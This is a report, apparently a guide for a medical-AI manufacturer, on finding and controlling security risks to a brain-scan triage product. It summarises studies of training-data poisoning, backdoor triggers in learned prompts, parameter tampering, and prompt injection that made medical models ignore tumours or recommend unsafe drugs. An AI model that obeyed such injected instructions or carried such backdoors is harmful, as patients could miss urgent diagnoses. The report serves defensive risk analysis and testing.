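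The 87% figure is the more worrying one for the scan-triage product, because an attacker would hide a bleed by removing it from the scan. Radiologists may be better or worse at spotting a missing bleed than a missing tumour, and the study tested only three radiologists. But the manufacturer's main late control is a radiologist opening the images, and that may not work if someone alters the scan before the radiologist sees it. The manufacturer would then depend on checking that each scan has not changed since it left the scanner.

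*The Other Side of the Stethoscope* (2026) reports a similar result with wholly synthetic chest X-rays. 17 experienced radiologists in 12 hospitals identified 41% of them without prompting, and 75% once they knew that some of the images were synthetic.

### Poisoned training data and models

Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular dataset for training language models, by adding false medical information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model became more likely to write medically harmful text when misinformation made up only 0.001% of its training tokens (words or parts of words). In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that would be one million tokens, or roughly ten books. An attacker would only need a way to get false text into the data, not access to the model or the company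 that trains it.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests wouldn't show the scan-triage manufacturer that its model had been poisoned. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the team works, describes a defence under development that checks a model's statements against a structured database of biomedical facts. This might catch a false claim about a drug, but general facts can't show whether a particular patient has a bleed.

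Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number of samples matters more than their share of the training data. They assume the attacker is an insider who contributes data as part of a normal job, such as a radiology technician.

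This matters for one of the controls mentioned earlier, a limit on how many training scans each hospital can supply. If 200 hospitals each send 40 scans a day, the retraining pool receives about 720,000 scans a quarter, 3,600 of them from each hospital. A limit of 1% of the pool would allow each hospital to send 7,200, so it would have no effect. To keep a malicious insider below 100 poisoned scans, the manufacturer would have to discard about 97% of every hospital's scans. The evidence that dataset size doesn't matter seems to come mainly from language models, so the manufacturer should test this on its own classifier rather than assume that a large pool protects it.

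Abtahi and colleagues also estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning. The estimate is a projection, and their eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, so neither belongs in the risk file as an observed frequency.

An attacker can also poison a model without altering its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a language model's parameters planted false medical facts while leaving its performance on other biomedical tasks intact. The manufacturer could detect later tampering by comparing the parameters with the supplier's original, provided the original was clean.

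That comparison would miss the attack in *BAPLe++* (2026). Developers can adapt a large medical model by training a small add-on, called a learned prompt, without changing the model itself. The attacker either trains the add-on for a customer or shares it in a public repository. The adapted model works normally until an image contains the attacker's trigger. If the scan-triage manufacturer used such an add-on, it would need to treat it as a separate asset with its own supplier.

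### Hidden instructions

The manufacturer can also find several experiments on prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, put instructions to ignore a tumour into medical images or the accompanying text. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, altered patients' messages to chatbots to make the chatbots recommend unsafe drugs.

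In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) attacked models that interpret surgical video. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) built a large test set for measuring how much an attack could harm a patient.

| Study | Systems | Attacker's access | Tests | Result | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | 4 general-purpose models | Can add text to an image or prompt | 594 attacks, using images from 18 patients | 33% to 67% succeeded, depending on the model | Ethical instructions, a second model as supervisor, and both together; only ethical instructions to one model clearly helped |
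| Lee, Jun and colleagues | 3 small commercial models, then 3 flagship models | Can change messages on their way to the model | 108 attacked and 108 normal dialogues; 15 attacks on flagship models | 94% succeeded on the small models; 14 of 15 on the flagship models | None beyond the models' own safeguards |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 models that interpret video | Can add text to the video or prompt | 100 clips, 8 tasks | Accuracy fell from 65–80% to 16–50% when false text stayed on screen | Step-by-step reasoning, with mixed results |
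| Lee, Jang and Choi | 13 open models, some specialised for medicine | Can write the question or a document that the model reads | 1,226 attacks among 9,697 cases | Varied with the model and the location of the instruction | Stricter system instructions, two kinds of filter, and a combination; fewer successful attacks didn't always mean fewer severe harms |

The percentages will soon be out of date, if they aren't already. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks better than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models have come out since. The models in the oncology study also missed 17% to 41% of tumours even without an attack, so few hospitals would have relied on them. The manufacturer should use these studies to choose which kinds of attack to try on its own language model, but should not copy the reported success rates into its risk file.

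Zhang and colleagues found that when the words "No bleeding detected" appeared on clips that showed bleeding, the best model's accuracy fell from 100% to 77%. When the text reported bleeding on clips without any, one model's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. The scan-triage file should therefore include drafts that report nonexistent bleeds as well as drafts that omit real ones.

The scan-triage language model takes only text as input, so the manufacturer can exclude the risk of instructions hidden in images until it switches to a model that also processes the scans.

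Lee, Jang and Choi distinguish attacks with a moderate effect from those that could seriously injure a patient. This is useful because a filter might block many harmless instructions and let the dangerous ones through. The weakness in their measurements is that a language model judged the harm, and their software could not read about 27% of its judgements. Their main results count those cases as unsafe, which is cautious but could make the models look more dangerous than they are.

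### How long the lists took

A manufacturer that checks only catalogues and official guidance will miss an attack until somebody adds it to them. The delay depends on what counts as the first demonstration. The dates below use early, widely known examples from AI in general:

- Szegedy and colleagues showed in December 2013 that tiny changes to an image could fool a deep neural network.
- Tramèr and colleagues copied commercial models by querying them, in a paper from August 2016.
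- Gu and colleagues used poisoned training images to plant a hidden trigger in August 2017.
- Riley Goodside publicised instructions that overrode a language model's original ones in September 2022, and Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection.

The catalogues in the table are the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and OWASP's first top-ten list for language models. Microsoft, MITRE and others published the matrix, which became ATLAS, in October 2020, and OWASP's list followed in August 2023. The device guidance in the table is FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices, which Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* dates to 7 January 2025.

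| Attack | Demonstration | Catalogue | Delay | FDA draft | Delay from demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | December 2013 | October 2020 | 6 years 10 months | January 2025 | 11 years 1 month |
| Model extraction | August 2016 | October 2020 | 4 years 2 months | January 2025 | 8 years 5 months |
| Poisoning with a hidden trigger | August 2017 | October 2020 | 3 years 2 months | January 2025, as data poisoning | 7 years 5 months |
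| Prompt injection | September 2022 | August 2023 | 11 months | Not among the threats listed in January 2025 | More than 2 years 4 months |

These figures depend on which documents are counted. NIST published a draft taxonomy in October 2019 that covered the first three attacks, and counting it would shorten each delay to a catalogue by a year. Industry reports or regulators outside the United States may also have mentioned some of the attacks before FDA did. FDA's own text is still a draft, and Blue Goat Cyber, a security company that works with device makers, described it as one in October 2026.

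Suppose a company finished the risk file for a chest X-ray classifier in June 2019. Finlayson and colleagues had published their attack on such a classifier 14 months earlier, but the Threat Matrix would not be published for another 16 months. An analyst who waited for a catalogue would have left the attack out of the file, even though a search for research on medical classifiers could have found it.

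The catalogue came first for prompt injection, which OWASP listed 18 months before the oncology study appeared in a journal. A company that wrote the risk file for a report-drafting product in 2024 and looked only for medical evidence could have missed an attack already at the top of a well-known list. The scan-triage manufacturer therefore needs to search the catalogues, the medical literature and general research on AI security.

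The long delays for the older attacks are probably a poor guide to future delays, because for much of that time there was no major catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month. Coverage has also improved. For example, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) matches one poisoning attack on a medical image model to three separate ATLAS techniques. The 11-month delay for prompt injection seems more representative, although it is only one case. The scan-triage manufacturer would release at least three new versions of its classifier in that time.

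The table also leaves out any demonstrated attack that no catalogue lists yet. The delay for such an attack is still growing, so an average of the delays in the table would be too short.

### Would an attacker really have that access?

The main objection to laboratory attacks is that researchers give themselves access that real attackers wouldn't have. Finlayson and colleagues' attacks did the most damage when they had a complete copy of the classifier. The systems they attack are often experimental too. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which studies prompt injection in medical systems made up of several AI agents, tested only research prototypes.

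Some attacks also seem unnecessary for anyone who has the access they require. In the test on flagship chatbots, Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to messages. Code that can do this could probably change the answer on the patient's screen directly, without manipulating the model. Deleting a scan is also simpler than altering it so that the classifier mislabels it, as the attack tree suggested.

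This is a good reason to rate some attacks as hard to carry out, or to deal with the break-in first. But a deleted scan is easier to notice than an altered one, since a radiologist who expects a scan will ask where it is. An attacker who wants the harm to look like an ordinary mistake therefore has a reason to alter the scan, even though that is harder.

Researchers have also shown that some of this access is possible. In a penetration test at a working hospital, Mirsky and colleagues covertly connected a device to a CT scanner and intercepted and altered scans. They found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 image archives exposed to the internet. One hospital in 2019 doesn't represent all hospitals today, but the manufacturer has to take this kind of access seriously.

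Other attackers already have legitimate access. Finlayson and colleagues describe a dermatologist who alters skin photographs so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that someone might add a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan to claim on an insurance policy. If that scan went through the scan-triage product, the classifier could move it ahead of the scan of a patient with a real bleed, even though the fraudster didn't intend to hurt anyone.

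The objection that laboratory attacks are unrealistic is weakest for the two that need the least access. Any outside clinic can send a referral letter, and every customer hospital can send scans for retraining. The manufacturer designed both routes into the product.

Recording the attacker's assumed access in each entry can deal with the remaining disagreements. For example, an entry that assumes "an attacker with the classifier's parameters and control of the scanner connection" justifies a lower exploitability rating than one that assumes "anyone who can send a letter".

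### Attacking the product before someone else does

Published experiments can't show whether an attack works on the scan-triage product, so the manufacturer needs to try the attack on it. In *adversarial testing*, specialists attack the model with altered inputs or poisoned data. In *penetration testing*, they try to break into the product and its surroundings. *Red-teaming* is broader because testers pursue an adversary's goal by any route they can find.

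The instructions to the testers affect what the manufacturer learns. If it asks them to try the 24 threats in its file, it will learn which controls fail but probably won't find a threat that isn't listed. If it gives them a goal instead, such as getting a bleed overlooked during a night shift, they might discover that slowing down the classifier makes the software release a draft unchecked. A manufacturer with ten days of testing could reasonably keep three or four of those days for open-ended attempts.

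The testers also need to work together. A penetration tester might report that the scanner connection accepts unsigned images and rate this a moderate problem. An adversarial testing specialist might find an image change that hides bleeds from the classifier but assume nobody could deliver it. Only someone who reads both reports will see that the whole attack is possible.

One successful attack proves that the risk exists in the tested version, under the tested conditions. The risk belongs in the file even if no catalogue mentions it, along with the testers' level of access and number of attempts. The manufacturer still has to judge how serious the risk is, and a clinician should help. A draft with a wrong date and a draft that omits a bleed may both count as successful prompt injections, but only the second is likely to injure someone.

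A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Suppose an instruction hidden in a referral letter works once in every 500 attempts. Testers who try 400 letters have a 45% chance of seeing no successes. Someone who sends 1,000 letters to the manufacturer's customers has about an 86% chance of at least one success. Real attackers can do better, because they can learn from the letters that fail.

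Testers may also miss a weakness because they used the wrong method. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis that quickly broke several promising defences. These defences had all worked by making it harder for the usual attacks to find a change that would fool the classifier. A manufacturer that tested such a defence only with those attacks would have wrongly concluded that its classifier was safe.

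The file should therefore describe a failed test narrowly, for example "Two testers without access to the parameters tried for three days and failed to hide a bleed". This description helps a reviewer judge how hard the attack is and helps the next testers decide what to try differently, but it doesn't justify deleting the threat.

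## Evidence from products in use, manufacturers and reviewers

Tests show what an attacker could do to a product, but not what has already happened to similar products on the market. A manufacturer can learn that from recalls, incident reports and published vulnerabilities. It can also find out what other manufacturers worry about and what regulators ask them. Any of these sources can reveal a risk that is missing from the file, although they are least likely to reveal an attack on an AI model.

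### Recalls and incident reports

FDA's public recall database lists cases in which a manufacturer corrected or removed a product that broke FDA's rules, sometimes just by issuing a software update. Another public FDA database, MAUDE, contains reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must submit some of these reports, and doctors and patients can add their own.

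Mitra and colleagues, who built the tools for finding false-data attacks, searched both databases for AI-enabled devices and found more than 1,460 adverse events from 2015 to 2024. About 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% involved injuries. None of the 13 most frequent problem labels refers to an attack.

Other researchers have studied overlapping records. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well MAUDE works for AI. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts recalls by root cause. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines US data with safety notices from 18 European countries.

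| Study | Count | Most common problems | Would a security problem show up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | Over 1,460 adverse events, 2015–2024 | Poor-quality images (421), no problem given (295), false negatives (103) | Only if the reporter recognised it |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 adverse event reports, 2010–2023 | Malfunctions (91%) | Only if the reporter recognised it |
| Chen and colleagues | 162 recalls in a group of 878 devices | Software design (42%), still under investigation (23%) | No, because none of the 42 root causes is security |
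| Ren and colleagues | 43 of 903 devices recalled, and 179 safety notices about 39 devices | Use of the device, software, wrong output | No, because they used 27 broad categories |

Chen and colleagues counted recall events and Ren and colleagues counted devices, which probably explains much of the gap between 162 and 43. Neither study set out to find attacks. Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether devices without good clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) had the same main aim in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

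A few products account for most of the incident reports. In Babic and colleagues' data, 594 of the 943 reports involve either a system for identifying microbes or a blood glucose monitor. They also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in their table the four largest product codes account for only 82%. Radiology triage software, the scan-triage product's category (FDA code QAS), had two reports. Such software may be safe, few hospitals may have used it, or people may rarely have reported its mistakes. FDA doesn't publish how often hospitals use each device, so there is no way to tell which from the database.

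These records are still useful for finding ordinary hazards. One recall that Mitra and colleagues describe involved 828 CT scanners whose software could attach the wrong orientation label to an image. If the scan-triage product received such a scan, its draft report could put a bleed on the wrong side of the brain. The manufacturer can ask whether someone could cause the same error deliberately by changing the label without altering the image. An analyst who thinks of evasion only as subtle noise in an image might miss this attack.

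Some recalls concern security. Mitra and colleagues found one that affected more than 90,000 insulin pump users because of a possible vulnerability in the pump's remote controller, and another that covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings an unauthorised person nearby might be able to change. Both recalls were about conventional weaknesses in how devices communicate, which could be exploited without attacking an AI model. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (2026) cites an FDA alert about a cybersecurity correction to the controller of Abiomed's Impella heart pump.

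A manufacturer also can't rely on incident reports to learn of a problem before a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no European safety notice. The researchers matched records by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, a manufacturer that read only incident reports about similar products would probably have missed many of the problems that led to recalls.

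### Why few recorded attacks doesn't mean few attacks

Incident reports can record some attacks. FDA has a problem code, number 2899, for unauthorised access or changes to software. The code appears in CISMeF's *Computer System Security Problem*, an entry in a French catalogue of health terms. According to TechNation, a trade magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment, hospitals can also report a vulnerability that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

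But the code is too general to distinguish a stolen password from a poisoned model. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that submitters choose the codes that best describe the failure. A radiologist who finds a missed bleed would most likely choose "false negative result", because the radiologist can see only the wrong result.

Even a mistake that nobody is trying to hide can be hard to trace. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart analysis came back negative and who later had serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result was wrong, and the manufacturer's investigation found that one of its analysts had made a mistake.

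They also point out that a single wrong prediction from an AI device may not be a malfunction. If a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working correctly. Only results from many patients can show whether its probabilities are right, and MAUDE collects individual cases.

Data from many patients helps reveal large problems, but a small attack can be hidden by the classifier's normal errors. Suppose a hospital uses the scan-triage product on 40 head scans a day, three of which show bleeding, and the classifier normally misses 5% of bleeds. It will miss about 55 bleeds a year, and that total will typically vary by about 7 by chance. If an attacker caused it to miss five more, five patients might die or be disabled, but the increase would be within the normal variation.

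The reports also leave out details that could connect related cases. All 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. If two hospitals reported missed bleeds caused by the same altered software, an analyst might be unable to tell that both happened on the same night.

Poor logs make this worse. Suppose the scan-triage software records only the time of each scan and its urgency score. To tell whether someone altered a scan, an investigator would need both the image as it left the scanner and the image the classifier received. If the hospital archive saved the altered version, comparing it with the classifier's input would show no difference.

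Outside the United States, it can be hard even to find the reports about AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed databases from 20 jurisdictions and found that most don't label devices as AI-enabled. They had tried using software to analyse the text of adverse event reports, but it wasn't accurate enough. Even when a device is known to contain AI, the reports may not show whether the AI caused the problem. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) discusses TruDi, a surgical navigation system. Users reported injuries and wrong locations after the manufacturer added AI, but the reports did not identify AI as the cause.

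A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much these losses can add up. Assume that radiologists notice half of the bleeds an attacker hides, and that hospitals report one in five of those to the manufacturer. The manufacturer checks one in 20 of these reports for tampering, and its logs let it confirm tampering half the time. It would then record only one attack in 400 as an attack. Even after 1,000 attacks, there would be about an 8% chance that its records contained none.

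This doesn't show that there have been 1,000 attacks, or even one. Secretly changing a diagnosis takes criminals more work than locking a hospital's computers and demanding a ransom, and it rarely makes money. The true number could therefore well be small, but the absence of records is weak evidence for that, and a manufacturer shouldn't use it to justify a low exploitability rating.

Vulnerability records are better evidence of what an attacker could exploit. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2023 industry study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products, 160 of them with publicly available attack code. They also read 140 medical vulnerability records from 1999 to 2018, in which common weaknesses included poor password handling and weak access control. These records describe exploitable weaknesses rather than actual attacks, and they mostly concern conventional software. For the scan-triage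 product, they could reveal an overlooked threat to the image archive or the operating system, but probably not a hidden trigger in the pretrained model.

### The Elekta attack

Attacks that stop a service are much harder to overlook. When ransomware hit the cloud services of Elekta, the radiotherapy company, hospitals didn't need a statistical analysis to know that something was wrong. This is one reason ransomware looks so much more common than manipulated diagnoses among known incidents, although it may really be more common too.

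The attack reached the hospitals through a supplier, so even a hospital with a well-protected network could have been affected. The risk is also more serious because the attack affected more than 170 facilities. If software that prioritises scans stops at one hospital, radiologists at a neighbouring hospital might help with the backlog, but they may have a backlog of their own if it stops at 170 hospitals on the same night. Assessing hospitals one at a time in the risk file would therefore underestimate this risk.

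Chase and colleagues warn that manufacturers don't always account for the downstream effects of attacks on cloud services, or identify the points where one failure would stop everything. Manufacturers may also struggle to test a cloud provider's security because they have to follow the provider's testing rules. Chase and colleagues suggest requiring suppliers to have contingency plans, and designing devices that keep working when the cloud is unavailable.

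The cloud service in the scan-triage product retrains the classifier, so the manufacturer might record an outage only as a delay to the next update. But if the hospital software also contacted the cloud to check its licence each time it started, the urgency flags would disappear at every hospital that restarted the software during the outage. The team would miss this risk unless they knew about the licence check, and someone in sales might know more about it than anyone in engineering.

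The attack on Elekta is a single case, so it can't show how often suppliers are attacked or which one will be next. But it disrupted patient care, so a manufacturer can't easily justify leaving its cloud provider out of the risk file on the grounds that this has never happened.

### What manufacturers and hospitals told MITRE

Interviews can reveal concerns that never reach a public database. For their April 2026 study, Chase and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed device manufacturers, healthcare organisations, cybersecurity and regulatory consultants, and security vendors. They describe the sample as broad but don't say how many people they interviewed.

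No universally adopted framework was found for the AI development life cycle and common system designs. Manufacturers can choose from several, including those from NIST, the FDA and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Two manufacturers could therefore each claim to have considered every stage of a product's life while using different lists of stages.

The end-of-life stage did not come up in any of the interviews. Chase and colleagues add that commonly used AI life-cycle documents don't appear to cover it in any detail. This is the best real example here of the problem with two teams that know the same catalogue. A manufacturer could take a life-cycle document, ask a range of experts whether anything was missing, and still not hear about end of life.

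The interviewers may not have asked about it. The study doesn't include the questions, so readers can't rule this out. If they didn't ask, they had overlooked it too, perhaps because they had read the same documents. They eventually noticed the gap because the stage was getting more attention elsewhere.

The gap matters for the scan-triage product, because hospitals often keep equipment after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Here are some threats that a team might find if it looked at this stage:

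- A hospital sells an old server without erasing it, and the buyer copies the classifier's parameters.
- The manufacturer lets an old web address expire. Someone else registers it and sends false updates to hospitals whose software still contacts it.
- The manufacturer closes the cloud service but keeps the retraining pool, and nobody is responsible for protecting the patient data in it.

None of these needs a new kind of attack. An analyst who knew about model extraction and supply-chain compromise could still miss them by assuming that the product's life ends with its last update. Working through the grid of assets, stages and attacks would have led the analyst to look for them, because the grid includes retirement as a stage.

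The interviews also didn't cover AI-generated code, including whether manufacturers ask their suppliers about it. Chase and colleagues suggest that such code could contain unusual bugs that existing security tools miss, because many of them look for well-established code patterns. This could affect even a device with no AI in it. The study can't show how many manufacturers use AI-generated code, but it gives the scan-triage manufacturer a reason to ask its suppliers about it.

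Older research outside medicine suggests that the people who build models may not recognise attacks on them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners often confused attacks on models with ordinary security threats. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) and found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how they perceived the threats.

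All three studies predate the widespread use of language models in products, so today's developers may well know more, especially about prompt injection. But practitioners can still report only the attacks they notice. If the engineers who train the scan-triage classifier say that nobody has ever attacked it, the manufacturer can't rule out an attack that they missed.

### What reviewers ask

A regulator's reviewers see applications from many companies, so they may notice a risk that one manufacturer has overlooked. Most of their questions are confidential, and there is little public evidence about them.

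Mitra and colleagues tried to judge manufacturers' security work from the summaries that FDA publishes for authorised devices. For over 65% of AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer either did not say how it had assessed security or used a method that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, but such mentions have become more common since. A public summary is much shorter than the application that FDA's reviewers read, so these figures are better evidence of what is disclosed publicly than of what risk files contain.

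*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA's cybersecurity questions specific to AI devices, on subjects such as data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. It links the increase to FDA's January 2025 draft guidance and to FDA's recognition of AAMI's report on machine-learning security, which lists 15 types of threat. The detail of the questions often surprises companies. Some questions concern products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port, or products for which FDA hadn't previously asked for security documents.

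Hogan Lovells's account is decent evidence that FDA asks these questions, but weak evidence of how much more often it now asks them. The firm advises manufacturers on their dealings with regulators, so it benefits if they expect difficult questions, and its clients may have harder applications than most. It gives no figures, and the number of AI devices has been growing, so the total number of questions could have risen even if FDA asked each applicant only as many as before. But the firm sees correspondence that outsiders don't, and a rise after new guidance is plausible.

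The questions about USB ports are the most useful part for finding missing risks. A manufacturer that had excluded a whole group of threats because its product "isn't connected" would have to explain what happens if a service engineer plugs in an infected memory stick. If a hospital could install scan-triage updates from a stick, the manufacturer would also have to explain what happens if the stick contains a tampered classifier.

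A question from FDA doesn't prove that the file has a gap, since the manufacturer may have analysed the threat and left the analysis out of its application. The lack of a question is even weaker evidence that the file is complete, because reviewers work from the documents they receive. If the scan-triage manufacturer never mentioned the program that labels its training scans, a reviewer would have little reason to ask about it.

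Less is public about notified bodies. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from their association for medical devices, explains that under the AI Act they will be able to request the training, validation and test data, run or commission extra tests if the documents don't provide clear evidence, and examine the source code if tests and audits aren't enough. The paper's list of subjects that will need more attention includes risk management, human oversight and logging, but not attacks on the model, although Team-NB describes the list as incomplete.

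Team-NB expects the main challenges to be administrative and legal, because manufacturers and notified bodies already have substantial experience with medical AI. But Team-NB represents notified bodies, so it has an interest in presenting them as ready. Experience in checking a classifier's accuracy also doesn't necessarily prepare someone to look for a hidden trigger.

An assessor would probably miss that kind of attack when testing on independent scans or reading the source code. The training data offers a better chance of finding it, since the trigger mark might appear on many scans labelled "no bleeding". But Team-NB warns that sharing such data securely and in line with privacy law may be too demanding in practice for both sides.

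## Assembling and maintaining a file that can be defended

Reviewers rarely see the training data or the hospital networks, so they depend on the manufacturer to explain why its evidence is good enough. The manufacturer can do this with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a product has some property, with the evidence attached. An assurance case for safety, like the one for the Nimrod, is usually called a safety case.

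FDA's 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* describes three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement about the product, such as "Instructions hidden in referral letters will not lead to signed reports that omit a bleed". *Evidence* includes test data, analysis and expert opinion. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Many authors add a fourth part, which states doubts about the claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls these doubts defeaters. One doubt about the claim on referral letters is that the check on drafts fails whenever the classifier has missed the same bleed.

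FDA had found problems with software, usability, reliability and manufacturing across many infusion pumps. Manufacturers had reported the causes of some problems as "unknown", but later analysis traced them to the design. In January 2011, FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases, and it tested them first on infusion pumps. The 2014 guidance recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete. FDA's reviewers compare a manufacturer's arguments with data from pumps already on the market.

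### What the manufacturer should claim

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump with three listed hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developers look for reasons their safety argument could be wrong. One is that the hazard list may be incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the developers add that hazard. To address the possibility that others are still missing, they argue that qualified people followed a rigorous, reviewed process, and they provide a system for reporting new hazards once the pump is in use.

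The reporting system is a good answer, but the argument about process is weaker. Hawkins uses that argument to support "sufficient confidence" that the list is complete, but a well-run process doesn't show that. The students in the first STRIDE experiment followed a defined process and still missed about two-thirds of the attacks on average. Professionals may do better, but nobody has measured by how much for medical AI.

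The scan-triage manufacturer could defend a more modest claim: "This version is acceptably safe in the hospitals described in its instructions, given the risks we found and our protection against those we missed." It would need to show that it has controlled the risks it found, that it searched in several different ways, that some controls work against unlisted attacks, and that it can detect and fix problems after sale. A reviewer can challenge each point, and none requires the file to be complete.

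Adding a figure such as "95% complete" would be a mistake. NASA (2016) examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that they can give implausible results.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

A team that sets out to argue that its product is safe may look mainly for supporting evidence. The best-known source of this criticism is Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research has shown it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

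Hawkins has developers look for challenges each time they add a level to the argument, well before any outside review. They can rebut a challenge, change the product or the argument, show why they are confident despite it, add a requirement for how people use the product, or monitor for signs that the challenge is right. They also keep a record of the challenges they have answered, so later readers can see the reasoning.

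This should help with doubts the developers can think of, but it won't help with a remote-support tool that none of them has heard of. The manufacturer therefore also needs an outsider whose job is to argue that the product isn't ready for release. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to find such doubts. This might be an inexpensive addition, though a model given only the manufacturer's documents will miss many of the things they omit.

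*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found hardly any serious research on whether assurance cases improve safety more than other uses of the same effort. Much of what exists is interviews and accounts of successful projects. All three authors work on safety cases, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. The lack of evidence is a good reason for a small company to keep the argument to a few pages and spend the rest of the budget on finding and controlling risks.

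### One procedure for the scan-triage product

The manufacturer can combine the methods from earlier sections in this order:

1. The team fixes the boundary of the analysis, including the hospital archive, the cloud service and the suppliers. It writes down its assumptions, such as "A radiologist opens every scan before signing", and names someone who would notice if each became false.
2. It analyses the product with STRIDE and STPA before anyone opens a catalogue. People who start with a list tend to stop where the list stops.
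3. It checks the result against two catalogues with different starting points. Here they are ATLAS, which is about attackers, and Huwyler's taxonomy, which includes failures without one.
4. A radiologist, a model trainer, a security tester and a hospital network engineer each write their own list of threats before seeing the file.
5. Testers attack the product, with some days set aside for open-ended goals. FDA recommends that penetration test reports state how independent the testers were and how long they tested. A manufacturer that uses outside testers should submit their original report, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward finding.
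6. The team records each threat it excluded, its reason, and what would make that reason untrue.
7. It traces every remaining threat to a control, a test of that control and a residual risk.

If a later step reveals a missing part, the team goes back to the first step and adds it. Steps 2 to 4 are hard to reorder because the team can't forget what is in a catalogue after reading it.

Here is an extract from the resulting coverage table, with invented results:

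| Threat | Found by | Control | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital sends training scans with a trigger mark and false reports | STRIDE, ATLAS, Huwyler, model trainer | Search for repeated marks | Testers planted 50 marks; the search found 46 | Acceptable only with a limit on how long any scan can wait |
| The software releases a draft before the urgency score arrives | STPA | The check holds the draft until it has a score | Testers delayed 200 scores; no draft got out early | Acceptable; some correct drafts arrive late |
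| A scanner update makes images darker | Huwyler | Brightness check before scoring | Testers darkened 300 scans; the check caught 291 | Acceptable; radiologists read flagged scans in order of arrival |
| An instruction in a referral letter changes a training label | Model trainer | Radiologists choose the label from a menu | Testers sent 100 letters; no label changed | Acceptable; radiologists can still choose wrongly |
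| An instruction hidden in a scan reaches the language model | Security tester | None; excluded because the model reads only text | None | Reopen if the model starts to read images |
| After a crash, the software loads an old classifier | Testing only | Recovery accepts only the current classifier | Testers forced 50 crashes; the right version loaded each time | Acceptable |

The team already knew that a malformed scan could crash the software, but had recorded this as an interruption of a few minutes. Testers who were trying to get a bleed overlooked during a night shift caused a crash and continued testing. They found that a recovery script, missing from every diagram, loaded the classifier from the original installation.

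That classifier scored scans from 0 to 10. The check on drafts was now designed for scores from 0 to 100 and treated anything below 60 as routine, so after a crash it let every draft through. STPA might have revealed this if anyone taking part had known what the script did.

The last method found a serious gap, so the manufacturer cannot assume that another method would find nothing. It can say in the file that it stopped because it had used up its ten days of testing.

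### Controls that work against attacks nobody listed

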